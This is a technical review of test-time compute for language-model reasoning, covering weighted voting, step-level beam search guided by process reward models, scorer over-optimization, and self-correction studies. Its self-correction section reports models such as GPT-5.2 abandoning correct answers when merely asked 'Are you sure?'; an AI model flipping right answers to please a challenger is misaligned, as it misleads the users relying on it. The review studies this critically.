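In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that weighting answers by their probability did not improve on a simple vote. On GSM8K, PaLM 540B scored 74.4% with the simple vote and 59.9% when each answer was weighted by the probability of its whole text. This weighting favors short chains, much as raw scores do in beam search. Correcting for length raised the score to 74.1%. The corrected weights were nearly equal, which means the model's probabilities were of little use for telling right solutions from wrong ones.

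Newer methods measure confidence in particular parts of the chain. DeepConf, which researchers at Meta and the University of California San Diego published in 2025, measures how concentrated the next-token probabilities are over stretches of the reasoning. It drops the chains whose stretches have the lowest confidence and weights the remaining votes by confidence. With 512 chains per problem, it raised GPT-OSS 120B's score on AIME 2025 from 97.0% with a simple vote to 99.9%. That test has only 30 problems, so the gain is less than one problem on average, and a harder test would better show how much the method helps.

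Chain-of-thought decoding uses confidence to find a chain in the first place. Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou proposed it in 2024 for models that tend to answer immediately. Their method takes the most probable first tokens, for example the top ten, and continues each one with greedy decoding. It then scores each output by the average gap between the two most probable tokens at the positions of the final answer:

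$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{answer}}\bigl(p_t^{(1)}-p_t^{(2)}\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. In the earlier question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. With invented probabilities, one output might start with "27" at 0.40, against 0.30 for the second most likely token, so $\Delta=0.10$. Another might start with "They", include the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and then give "9" at 0.95 against 0.03, so $\Delta=0.92$. The method picks 9. Wang and Zhou also tried adding up the scores of outputs with the same answer, which is a form of weighted voting.

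This works when a model is more confident in an answer after reasoning than without it. But $\Delta$ mostly measures whether the answer follows from the chain. A chain with the error 23 − 20 = 13 can lead to the answer 19 with just as much confidence. Like beam search, the method needs token probabilities. It is probably less useful for reasoning models, which write a chain anyway.

### Does voting make the wording matter less?

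Few studies have directly tested how voting changes the effect of rewording a question. In principle, voting reduces the effect if the right answer stays well ahead, but increases it if the rewording puts a wrong answer in front. Suppose rewording a two-answer question lowers the chance of a right answer from 0.9 to 0.8. With five votes, accuracy falls only from 99% to 94%, which halves the effect. But if the rewording lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0.4, accuracy with five votes falls from 68% to 32%, which nearly doubles the effect.

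An experiment by Wang and colleagues comes close to a direct test. They replaced the numbers in the reasoning of their worked examples with random ones and gave the flawed examples to LaMDA 137B, another Google model:

| Method | Correct examples | Flawed examples | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 17.1% | 14.9% | 2.2 points |
| Voting over 40 chains | 27.7% | 23.4% | 4.3 points |

The paper presents this as evidence that voting makes a model more robust to imperfect prompts. Voting improved accuracy with both sets of examples, but the flaws reduced accuracy more with voting than without it, even in relative terms (16% against 13%).

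Another option is to vote across several wordings of the prompt, so that no single wording decides the answer. Wang and colleagues tried this with LaMDA on GSM8K, using greedy decoding for each version. Voting across three sets of examples raised accuracy from 17.1% to 18.6%, and voting across 40 orders of the same examples raised it to 19.2%. Both gains are much smaller than the 10.6 points from sampling 40 chains with one prompt.

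The effect on consistency can be larger. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) had language models label texts for social science research and combined the labels from up to ten rewordings of the instructions. The average agreement score rose to 0.95 with ten rewordings, and even a few helped noticeably. But the labels did not necessarily become more accurate, because if a model misunderstands a category in the same way under every wording, the wrong label wins the vote.

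## When does searching over reasoning steps help or hurt?

Voting works only if the model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. A scorer that recognizes good reasoning can do better, because it can pick out a right answer that appears only once. It can also compare several possible next steps partway through a solution, so that the model continues only the most promising. But a search finds whatever scores highest, including steps that the scorer rates highly by mistake.

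### How the search works

In step-level beam search, the unit is a whole reasoning step, such as a line of algebra or a short paragraph, instead of a single token. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, use this version:

1. Sample $N$ possible first steps.
2. Score each one.
3. Keep the best $N/M$ and discard the others.
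4. Sample $M$ continuations of each, which makes $N$ candidates again, and return to the second step until the solutions are complete.

With $N=16$ and $M=4$, the search always keeps four partial solutions and writes four continuations of each.

The score often comes from a process reward model, which is trained to estimate whether each step is correct. Snell and colleagues trained theirs without human labels. They sampled several completions of each partial solution and checked how often these reached the right answer. If six of eight completions succeed, the reward model should learn to output 0.75.

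A cheaper score is the model's own perplexity, which measures how unpredictable it finds a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 0.1, it is 10. Choosing the lowest perplexity is the same as choosing the highest average log-probability, which is what token-level beam search does with full length normalization.

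Best-of-n selection is simpler. The model writes $n$ complete solutions independently, and the scorer then picks one. This method never discards a good solution halfway, but it uses as much compute on hopeless attempts as on promising ones.

This waste matters most on long problems. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete solution is right about once in a million attempts, so best-of-n will almost never find one. A search that generates 16 candidates for every step will nearly always have a right one among them. With a perfect scorer, it would solve the problem 99.97% of the time after generating 320 steps.

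### Searching too hard

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 MATH problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search did clearly better with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind.

The effect of beam search depended on how hard the problem was. The problems were sorted into five levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew. On the next two it consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest level neither method made much progress. Choosing the better method for each level gave about the same accuracy with 16 solutions as best-of-n with 64. This comparison leaves out the considerable compute needed to measure difficulty.

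The decline on easy problems looks like over-optimization, where selecting for a high score eventually stops selecting for what the score is supposed to measure. Some searches ended with repetitive steps that added no information, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. Snell and colleagues had also tried a scorer trained on another model's solutions, and even best-of-n easily found wrong answers that this scorer rated highly.

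### Same search, different scorers

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested how much the scorer matters by changing only the scorer. They gave three small models 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, which covers ten subjects including mathematics, medicine and logic. At width $k$, the search keeps $k$ partial solutions and writes $k$ continuations of each, so it chooses among $k^2$ candidates at every step. Width 1 is a single sample with no selection. The table gives average accuracy over the subjects and three random seeds:

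| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Process reward model | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Process reward model | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
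| Mistral 7B | Process reward model | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

At a beam width of 4, perplexity scoring left Qwen unchanged but lowered Llama by 5.4 points and Mistral by 3.9. Scoring with the process reward model raised Qwen by 3.4 points, Llama by 6.2 and Mistral by 8.9.

The losses are less certain than the gains. If we treat the runs at different widths as independent, the two losses are 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Each of the three gains is about two standard errors, and chance would be unlikely to produce all three. So there is fairly good evidence that the process reward model helps and that perplexity doesn't, but weaker evidence that perplexity hurts.

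The baseline is also easy to beat, because the model generates only one candidate per step at width 1 and up to 16 at width 4. Dalal and colleagues didn't test voting or best-of-n with the same amount of computation.

### An estimate of the largest useful pool

Dalal and colleagues explain their results by a bias that comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose a pool of $n$ candidates contains one right step of quality $\mu_c$ and $n-1$ wrong steps of quality $\mu_w$, with a gap of $\Delta=\mu_c-\mu_w>0$. The scorer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. In a large pool, the luckiest wrong step then has an expected score of about

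$$\mu_w+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}.$$

The right step gets no such boost on average, because there is only one of it. Its expected score stays ahead as long as $\Delta>\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. Solving for $n$ gives their estimate of the largest useful pool:

$$\hat n=1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The largest useful width is the square root of this, rounded down. Searching with a larger width is expected to make answers worse. A slightly better scorer would allow a much larger pool, because the ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ appears squared inside an exponential.

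However, the model they describe doesn't predict any harm. The relevant question is whether picking the top score is better than picking a candidate at random, which is what a single sample does. The right candidate comes out on top with probability

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(z)\,\Phi\left(z+\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)^{n-1}dz,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. If $\Delta$ is zero, all the candidates are equivalent and this is exactly $1/n$. Any positive $\Delta$ makes it larger. The last two columns of this table use the whole number nearest to $\hat n$ as the pool size:

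| $\Delta/\sigma$ | $\hat n$ | Largest useful width | Top score is right | Random pick is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 63% | 33% |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 | 70% | 6% |
| 3 | 91.0 | 9 | 69% | 1% |

Selection is still far better than chance at the supposed limit, and it stays better than chance beyond it. With $\Delta/\sigma=1$ and a pool of 16, the top-scored candidate is right 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random one.

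The chance of success falls as the pool grows only because the model assumes that there is one right step, however many steps the language model writes. If each candidate instead has a 25% chance of being right and $\Delta/\sigma=1$, the top-scoring candidate is right 45% of the time in a pool of 4 and 64% in a pool of 16, compared with 25% for a single sample. Wider search keeps helping in this case, even though $\hat n$ is only 2.6.

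Dalal and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They call their estimate a lower bound on the safe width and say that search may continue to help beyond it, which conflicts with their conclusion that wider search degrades performance. They didn't measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, but inferred a low ratio for perplexity from the lack of improvement, so the lack of improvement can't count as a successful prediction. Results with the process reward model were still improving at width 4, the widest they tried, so the experiment never reached a turning point.

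### What could explain the losses?

If the losses with perplexity scoring are real, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The simplest possibility is that $\Delta$ is negative, so wrong steps score higher on average than right ones. Suppose 75% of the candidates are right, but the wrong ones score one $\sigma$ higher on average. The top-scored candidate is then right only 55% of the time in a pool of 4 and 36% of the time in a pool of 16.

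Scoring steps by perplexity rewards predictable text, so it could plausibly favor a step that repeats an earlier one over a careful correction or an unusual but necessary idea.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, prove that search guided by the model's own probabilities can work well on long problems, where best-of-n may need exponentially many samples. But they assume that the right path is more probable than every alternative at every depth. Greedy decoding would already find the right answer to such a problem if it had the exact probabilities, but they assume it must estimate them from samples. They also construct a case that violates the first assumption, in which a search of width 1 discards the right path at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

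Search can also hurt when the scores of wrong steps are noisier than those of right steps. Suppose the right step always scores 1, while wrong steps average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Each wrong step then has a 69% chance of scoring below 1. In a pool of four with one right step, the right step has the highest score $0.69^3$, or 33%, of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. In a pool of 16 with one right step, it has the highest score only 0.4% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Enlarging the pool can therefore make search much worse than picking at random, even though right steps score higher on average.

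Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyze this for best-of-n in general. Let $Q(u)$ be the share of right answers among those at position $u$ in the score ranking, where 0 is the bottom and 1 the top. The accuracy of the selected answer is then

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates at the top of the ranking. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time. A scorer can therefore rank most answers well and still fail if its highest scores go to wrong answers.

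How good the top-scored answers are depends on the noise in the scores. Gui and colleagues prove that independent Gaussian noise of equal size never makes best-of-n worse as $n$ grows, which supports the objection to $\hat n$. With heavy-tailed noise, where extreme errors are more common, accuracy eventually returns to that of a random pick. If the noise is largest for poor answers, accuracy can fall below that. In one such simulation, larger pools did worse even though the scorer had a rank accuracy of 83%. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) also simulated pools of up to 65,536 and found that true quality rose steadily as pools grew under Gaussian noise, but hardly rose under the most extreme heavy-tailed noise.

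On real data, such failures seem to be uncommon, at least in small pools. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and scorer with 32 answers per question and found few failures at the top of the ranking, all in programming. In a separate test with up to 256 answers per problem, accuracy did not clearly decline for any of four scorers when they were given both question and answer. When one of them was given only the answers to MATH-500 problems, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and had fallen by 6 points at 256.

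These results are for complete answers, so they don't show which explanation is right for Dalal and colleagues' searches. Their closer look at Mistral on high-school biology doesn't answer that question either. In one search, a wrong path scored −3.0405, slightly better than the right path's −3.0496. In 25 cases where width 4 failed and a single sample succeeded, the wrong path consistently had the better score. But a search that selects for high scores will tend to find them whether its answers are right or wrong. To see whether perplexity favors wrong steps, we would also need the cases where width 4 succeeded and the single sample failed. A better test would compare the scores of right and wrong steps directly on problems with known solutions.

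### Why discarding steps early is risky

Step-level search scores partial solutions many times, often when little of the solution has been written. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured the correlation between a process reward model's scores and whether the final answer was right. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on types of problems the reward model had not seen in training.

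Beam search cannot recover a path it has discarded, so the risk of losing the right one compounds with every step, as the risk of error does in a chain of thought that never corrects its mistakes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs an extreme case in which the right path looks poor at first. When the solution has 40 steps, beam search discards the right path by the halfway point at every beam width up to 524,288.

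This gives search a weakness that best-of-n doesn't have, which can explain why search loses to best-of-n even when it beats a single sample. Cinquin and colleagues compared the methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems with a 7B model from the Qwen2.5-Math family. Best-of-8 solved 72.7% of the problems, the best version of beam search 71.9% and a majority vote 71.4%. The gap between best-of-8 and beam search is not statistically significant, but beam search generated much more text. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 79.8% of the problems, so a better scorer could have added up to seven points without any search.

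### Harder problems and stronger models

Snell and colleagues found that search helped most on fairly hard problems, but later results are less encouraging. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured how often at least one of a method's solutions was right. With one solution per problem, search guided by a process reward model beat independent sampling by 2.5 to 18.9 percentage points, depending on problem difficulty. With 32 solutions, search trailed by 11.6 points on the easiest level and by around 40 points on the three hardest.

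Most failures were traced to the scorer. In searches guided by a related scorer, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, between 77% and 89% of failed searches had found a correct partial solution and then discarded it. The comparison with independent sampling overstates the practical loss, though. Independent samples are more varied, so at least one is more likely to be right, but the user still has to identify it.

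Whether search helps also depends on the size of the model. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on MATH-500. Search did better than best-of-n for the small models but worse for the large ones. Among models below 7 billion parameters, best-of-n did better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, much as Snell and colleagues had found. At 72 billion, best-of-n did better at every level of difficulty. According to the paper, this is because a strong model can usually produce a good next step without search.

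The same paper shows how badly a scorer can transfer to another model. One process reward model gave high scores to short solutions, and the search ended in short, wrong answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, search guided by the process reward model Math-Shepherd did worse than a majority vote. Dalal and colleagues also used Math-Shepherd, so their gains over a single sample might disappear in a comparison with voting. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which used the same language model and beam width throughout, how the scorer was trained also made a large difference.

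Reasoning models seem to gain little from searching by probability. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight models on AIME and the GPQA Diamond science questions, using beam search to keep the most probable partial texts. The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 and QwQ 32B fell sharply at widths above 2, while GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B stayed level or declined. These results agree with the perplexity results on smaller models, but they don't show how well a good process reward model would work with the same systems.

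### Making the search less dependent on its scorer

If a scorer overrates one line of reasoning, it probably overrates similar ones as well, and they can fill the whole beam. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, therefore choose a set of partial solutions that score well but differ from one another. They maximize

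$$\sum_i s_i-B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}},$$

where the sums run over the chosen set, $s_i$ is a solution's score, $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two solutions (1 if they are identical) and $B$ reflects how large the scorer's errors might be. With $B=1$, two identical solutions that each score 0.9 get $1.8-2=-0.2$. Two unrelated ones with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 get $1.6-1.41=0.19$, so the method keeps those.

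On MATH-500, this improved on ordinary step-level search by 0.6 to 4.4 points with two small models. The paper's headline gain of 17% to 35% comes in large part from the small AIME sets, where a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a doubling. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-n, lowering the scores of answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. With this change, accuracy on GSM8K kept rising with the number of samples.

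Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the scores on 100 problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, while their method lost 1.4%. Independent noise is a fairly mild test because it doesn't favor any particular mistake. A scorer that consistently rates one wrong approach too highly would be harder to guard against, especially if most candidates use that approach.

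## Does asking a model to rethink its answer fix mistakes or add them?

A search needs a scorer, and the easiest one to use is the model that wrote the answer. A user can ask it to recheck its answer and correct any mistakes, with no extra training or software. This may fix a wrong answer, but it may also make a right answer wrong.

### When revising pays off

Let $p$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $c$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision then changes accuracy by

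$$(1-p)r-pc.$$

With $p=0.8$, $r=0.2$ and $c=0.1$, the model repairs 4 answers in every 100 and spoils 8, so accuracy falls by 4 points. It is twice as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it has four times as many right answers to spoil. With $p=0.5$, the same rates would raise accuracy by 5 points.

Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when $p=r/(r+c)$, which is 67% in this example. If the rates stayed the same in every round, accuracy would drift towards 67% from either side, so further rounds would not restore the accuracy of the model that started at 80%. A model that is right 95% of the time must be 19 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to maintain its accuracy.

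### Self-rethinking

Tong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?*, proposed showing the model examples of past mistakes. They collected wrong chains of thought from PaLM 2 on a set of more than half a million questions. They then gave PaLM 2 the right answers and had it explain what had gone wrong. Their method, self-rethinking, uses these records:

1. The model answers the question with a chain of thought.
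2. It receives its own answer and a random selection of stored mistakes, with their types and causes and both right and wrong solutions. The prompt asks whether it has made a similar mistake.
3. If it replies that it has not, the answer stands. Otherwise it writes a new solution.
4. The check repeats until the model accepts its answer or reaches a limit of $k$ rounds.

In the paper's example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The model first doubles 48 instead of halving it, which gives 96 clips for May and 144 in total. After comparing its answer with the stored mistakes, it corrects the figures to 24 and 72. The paper's appendix lists this question and its solution among the examples of mistakes, so the example illustrates the procedure but isn't evidence that it works on new questions.

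The main experiment allowed one round, which takes two or three calls to the model per question, and compared it with a vote over three samples. These are some of PaLM 2's accuracies:

| Method | GSM8K | LogiQA (logic) | OpenbookQA (science) | Critical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain-of-thought | 56.29% | 41.05% | 82.66% | 51.98% |
| Self-refine | 34.74% | 35.99% | 28.75% | 12.28% |
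| Self-consistency, three samples | 58.38% | 42.88% | 87.61% | 22.58% |
| Self-rethinking | 65.13% | 49.12% | 87.71% | 54.53% |

GPT-4 had little room to improve on GSM8K. It went from 97.93% to 98.02%, or about one more problem out of 1,319.

Much of PaLM 2's large gain on GSM8K may come from the added examples, since self-rethinking includes stored mistakes with their correct solutions, while plain chain-of-thought had no examples. When Tong and colleagues gave PaLM 2 eight worked examples, ordinary chain-of-thought reached 64.56%, almost the same as self-rethinking without them. With the eight examples, self-rethinking reached 70.15%, a gain of 5.6 points over chain-of-thought, but it used two to three times as many calls.

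The prompt's information about mistakes seems to matter little. A version without the mistake types, the causes or either kind of example scored 64.30% on GSM8K and 50.21% on LogiQA, against 65.13% and 49.21% for the full version. The paper presents this as evidence that the method is flexible, but it is at least as good evidence that most of the method's effect comes from the second attempt.

Some of the baselines are also hard to believe. OpenbookQA questions have four options, so self-refine's 28.75% is barely better than guessing. On critical reasoning, a vote over three chains scored less than half as much as a single chain, which voting alone can't explain. If single chains are right 52% of the time, the right answer should get a majority of the three votes at least 46% of the time, however much difficulty varies between questions. Different settings or a grading error are more likely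 causes.

Raising the limit from 1 round to 24 added 8.11 points on GSM8K. But 24 rounds can take 49 calls, so the fair comparison would be with a vote over 49 chains. The experiments also didn't add typos, paraphrases or misleading text to the questions, so they measure accuracy and not robustness.

### Revising without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, gave the name intrinsic self-correction to revision that relies only on the model itself. They had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. For comparison, they also ran a version that used the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was right:

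| Model and test | First answer | One round | Two rounds | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

After two rounds of rethinking, all four models in the study were less accurate on every test they took. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, though, so a 4-point drop in its accuracy means eight fewer correct answers.

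Several earlier papers reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found three faults in their designs. The most serious was using the answer key, which made it impossible for the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. On a multiple-choice test, it also lets random guessing raise the score. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the five-option CommonsenseQA questions wrong. Picking at random from the remaining options, twice, would correct half of those answers and raise accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

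Another fault was comparing methods that used different numbers of responses. With nine responses per problem, several copies of GPT-3.5 debating their answers solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems, while a simple vote solved 88.2%.

The last fault, a weak first prompt, affected the results for self-refine, a method in which a model writes feedback on its own draft, uses it to revise the draft, and repeats. Madaan and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and reported that it raised scores from 44.0 to 67.0 on a test of writing text that includes a given set of concepts. But their feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-refine lowered the score to 75.1.

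### Why do models give up right answers?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, asked models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and then wrote, "Are you sure? Think and answer again." The last column of this table follows from the other three:

| Model | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
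| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 8% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.2% | 69.0% | 28% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 59% | 67% |

Llama 3.1 8B changed most of its answers, whether they were right or wrong, and ended up no more accurate than a coin toss. The reasoning model R1 lost much less accuracy than V3, but mainly because it changed fewer answers, both right and wrong.

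One of several explanations Zhang and colleagues offer is that the models' answers waver. When they repeated the same challenge for ten rounds, GPT-3.5 changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times. In Llama models, they estimated which answer each layer of the network favored, and the favored answer switched more often after the challenge than before it. In Llama 3 8B, "Are you sure?" had almost the same internal effect as "You are wrong."

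They also found what they call prompt bias. When a model gave up a right answer, the request to reconsider had usually influenced its answer more than the question had. They estimated this by deleting parts of the input and measuring how the probability of the answer changed. Repeating the question after the request reduced the failures.

Failures on longer tasks, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated household, have been compared to human biases such as overthinking and perfectionism, but the evidence here is weaker. Failed runs of o1-mini contained an average of 15.4 "think" steps, against 5.3 in normal runs. However, a run that is going badly also lasts longer, so the extra thinking could be a result of the failure.

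Newer models differ widely in how well they rethink their answers. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked models "Are you sure?" after each answer to 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. Gemini 3 Pro corrected 7 wrong answers and made 2 right ones wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 10 and made 9 wrong. GPT-5.2 corrected 6 but made 72 wrong, which cut its score from 133 to 67. When the follow-up was "You are wrong!" instead, GPT-5.2 changed only 30 right answers to wrong ones, but Claude changed 93 of its 131. The paper doesn't state how much reasoning each model could do, so these figures may not hold at other reasoning settings.

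The wording of a request to rethink an answer affects accuracy even when the request doesn't challenge the answer. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, tried five wordings on medical exam questions. Asking GPT-4o mini to reflect critically raised its accuracy from 62.1% to 63.7%, while asking it to check whether its answer was wrong lowered it to 52.5%. The request to reflect critically lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 55.6% to 43.4%. Across models and wordings on GSM8K, prompts that changed more wrong answers also changed more right ones. The prompt may mostly affect how readily a model changes its answer and do little to help it recognize mistakes.

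In one experiment, Gemini solved 37.3% of the GSM8K problems when it answered without showing any working, and 88.1% after reflecting. But it solved 93.1% with ordinary chain-of-thought and no reflection, so the reflection prompt had mainly given it a chance to do the working it had skipped.

A model may also give its own review extra weight because it wrote it. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options, then showed them these arguments after they had answered correctly. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers. That rose to 30.4% when the prompt added that GPT-5.1 had written the argument in an earlier session. Adding this note raised the rate for all seven models tested. If this carries over to self-correction, a faulty review could do more harm than the same text from another source.

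### When the answer is easy to check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the task is to make a logical formula true by choosing true or false for each variable. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only means substituting the values. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, compared SAT with other tasks, including multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems. Dividing their counts by the number of wrong and right first answers gives the repair and spoiling rates:

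| Model | SAT, repaired | SAT, spoiled | BBEH, repaired | BBEH, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 57% | 1% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% | 0% | 25% | 4% |

On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and changed almost none of their right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on SAT but fell from 35.0% to 34.5% on the BBEH questions. This is good evidence that revision helps when a model can check its answer, although Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with voting or with a longer first attempt.

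Revision can raise accuracy but make answers less stable. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after revision, even though 77% of its initially correct answers became wrong. Because its initial accuracy was so low, some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses that the second attempt didn't repeat.

The break-even formula also suggests that revision should help most on questions a model usually gets wrong. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, found this pattern with GPT-3.5. They sampled several answers to each question, had the model criticize each one, and then asked for a final answer. On questions that needed facts from more than one document, overall accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%. But criticism helped when most of the sampled answers were wrong, and on harder questions it still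 helped when a somewhat larger share were right.

Strong models may also make mistakes that are harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors on 500 mathematics problems, while a DeepSeek model fixed 16.7%. However, the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors and fixed about five of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

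One remedy is to ask again only when the model seems unsure. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) did this for about 7,300 of 12,032 questions. It corrected 2,912 wrong answers and made 107 right ones wrong, raising overall accuracy from 60.72% to 84.03%. Leaving confident answers alone protects many right ones. But among the uncertain questions, revision corrected 69% of the wrong answers, a rate so high that the first prompt may simply have been poor, as with Gemini's missing working. Using the second prompt from the start would show how much of the gain comes from rethinking.

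Reviewing can also help when the finished text is easier to judge than the input. Liu and colleagues collected 445 offensive and 482 harmless French sentences that three models had all translated into English. When GPT-4o mini reviewed the translations, it withheld 75.8% of the offensive ones and kept 97.8% of the harmless ones. When it screened only the French sentences, it caught offensive ones about as often but let through only 82.9% of the harmless ones.

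### What an outside check changes

A test suite, a calculator or a proof checker can check whether an answer is right without relying on the model's judgment. If the check never rejects a right answer, revision can't make a right answer wrong, so $c=0$ and accuracy changes by $(1-p)r$, which is never negative.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of check on puzzles that a short program can verify. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to improve each answer. In one setup GPT-4 criticized its own answers, and in others a program checked them. The table gives the share of 100 puzzles solved:

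| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-critique | Program says right or wrong | Program names first error | Same prompt until program accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Color a graph | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Stack blocks | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Stack blocks, with disguised wording | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique failed mainly because GPT-4 rejected its own correct answers. It rejected 96% of valid graph colorings and 97% of valid plans in the disguised block puzzle. The loop then moved on to later, worse attempts. In the ordinary block puzzle, GPT-4 rejected only 15% of valid plans, and self-critique raised the score.

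For the last column, the program gave GPT-4 the original prompt up to 15 times, without telling it that earlier attempts had failed, and kept the first right answer. On most of the puzzles, this worked about as well as feedback, so Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from many guesses and a reliable check. They pass too quickly over an exception, the ordinary block puzzle. Naming the first error in that puzzle raised the score from 60% to 87%, so detailed feedback can help a model that is able to use it.

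Real checks are often imperfect. Suppose a model tries again until a test suite accepts its program, and the tests accept every right program but also a share $f$ of wrong ones. If the attempts are independent, the accepted program is right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

With $f=0.1$, this is 87% for a model that is right 40% of the time, but 34% for one that is right 5% of the time. Weak tests therefore do the most damage on hard problems, because the model makes many wrong attempts for each right one.

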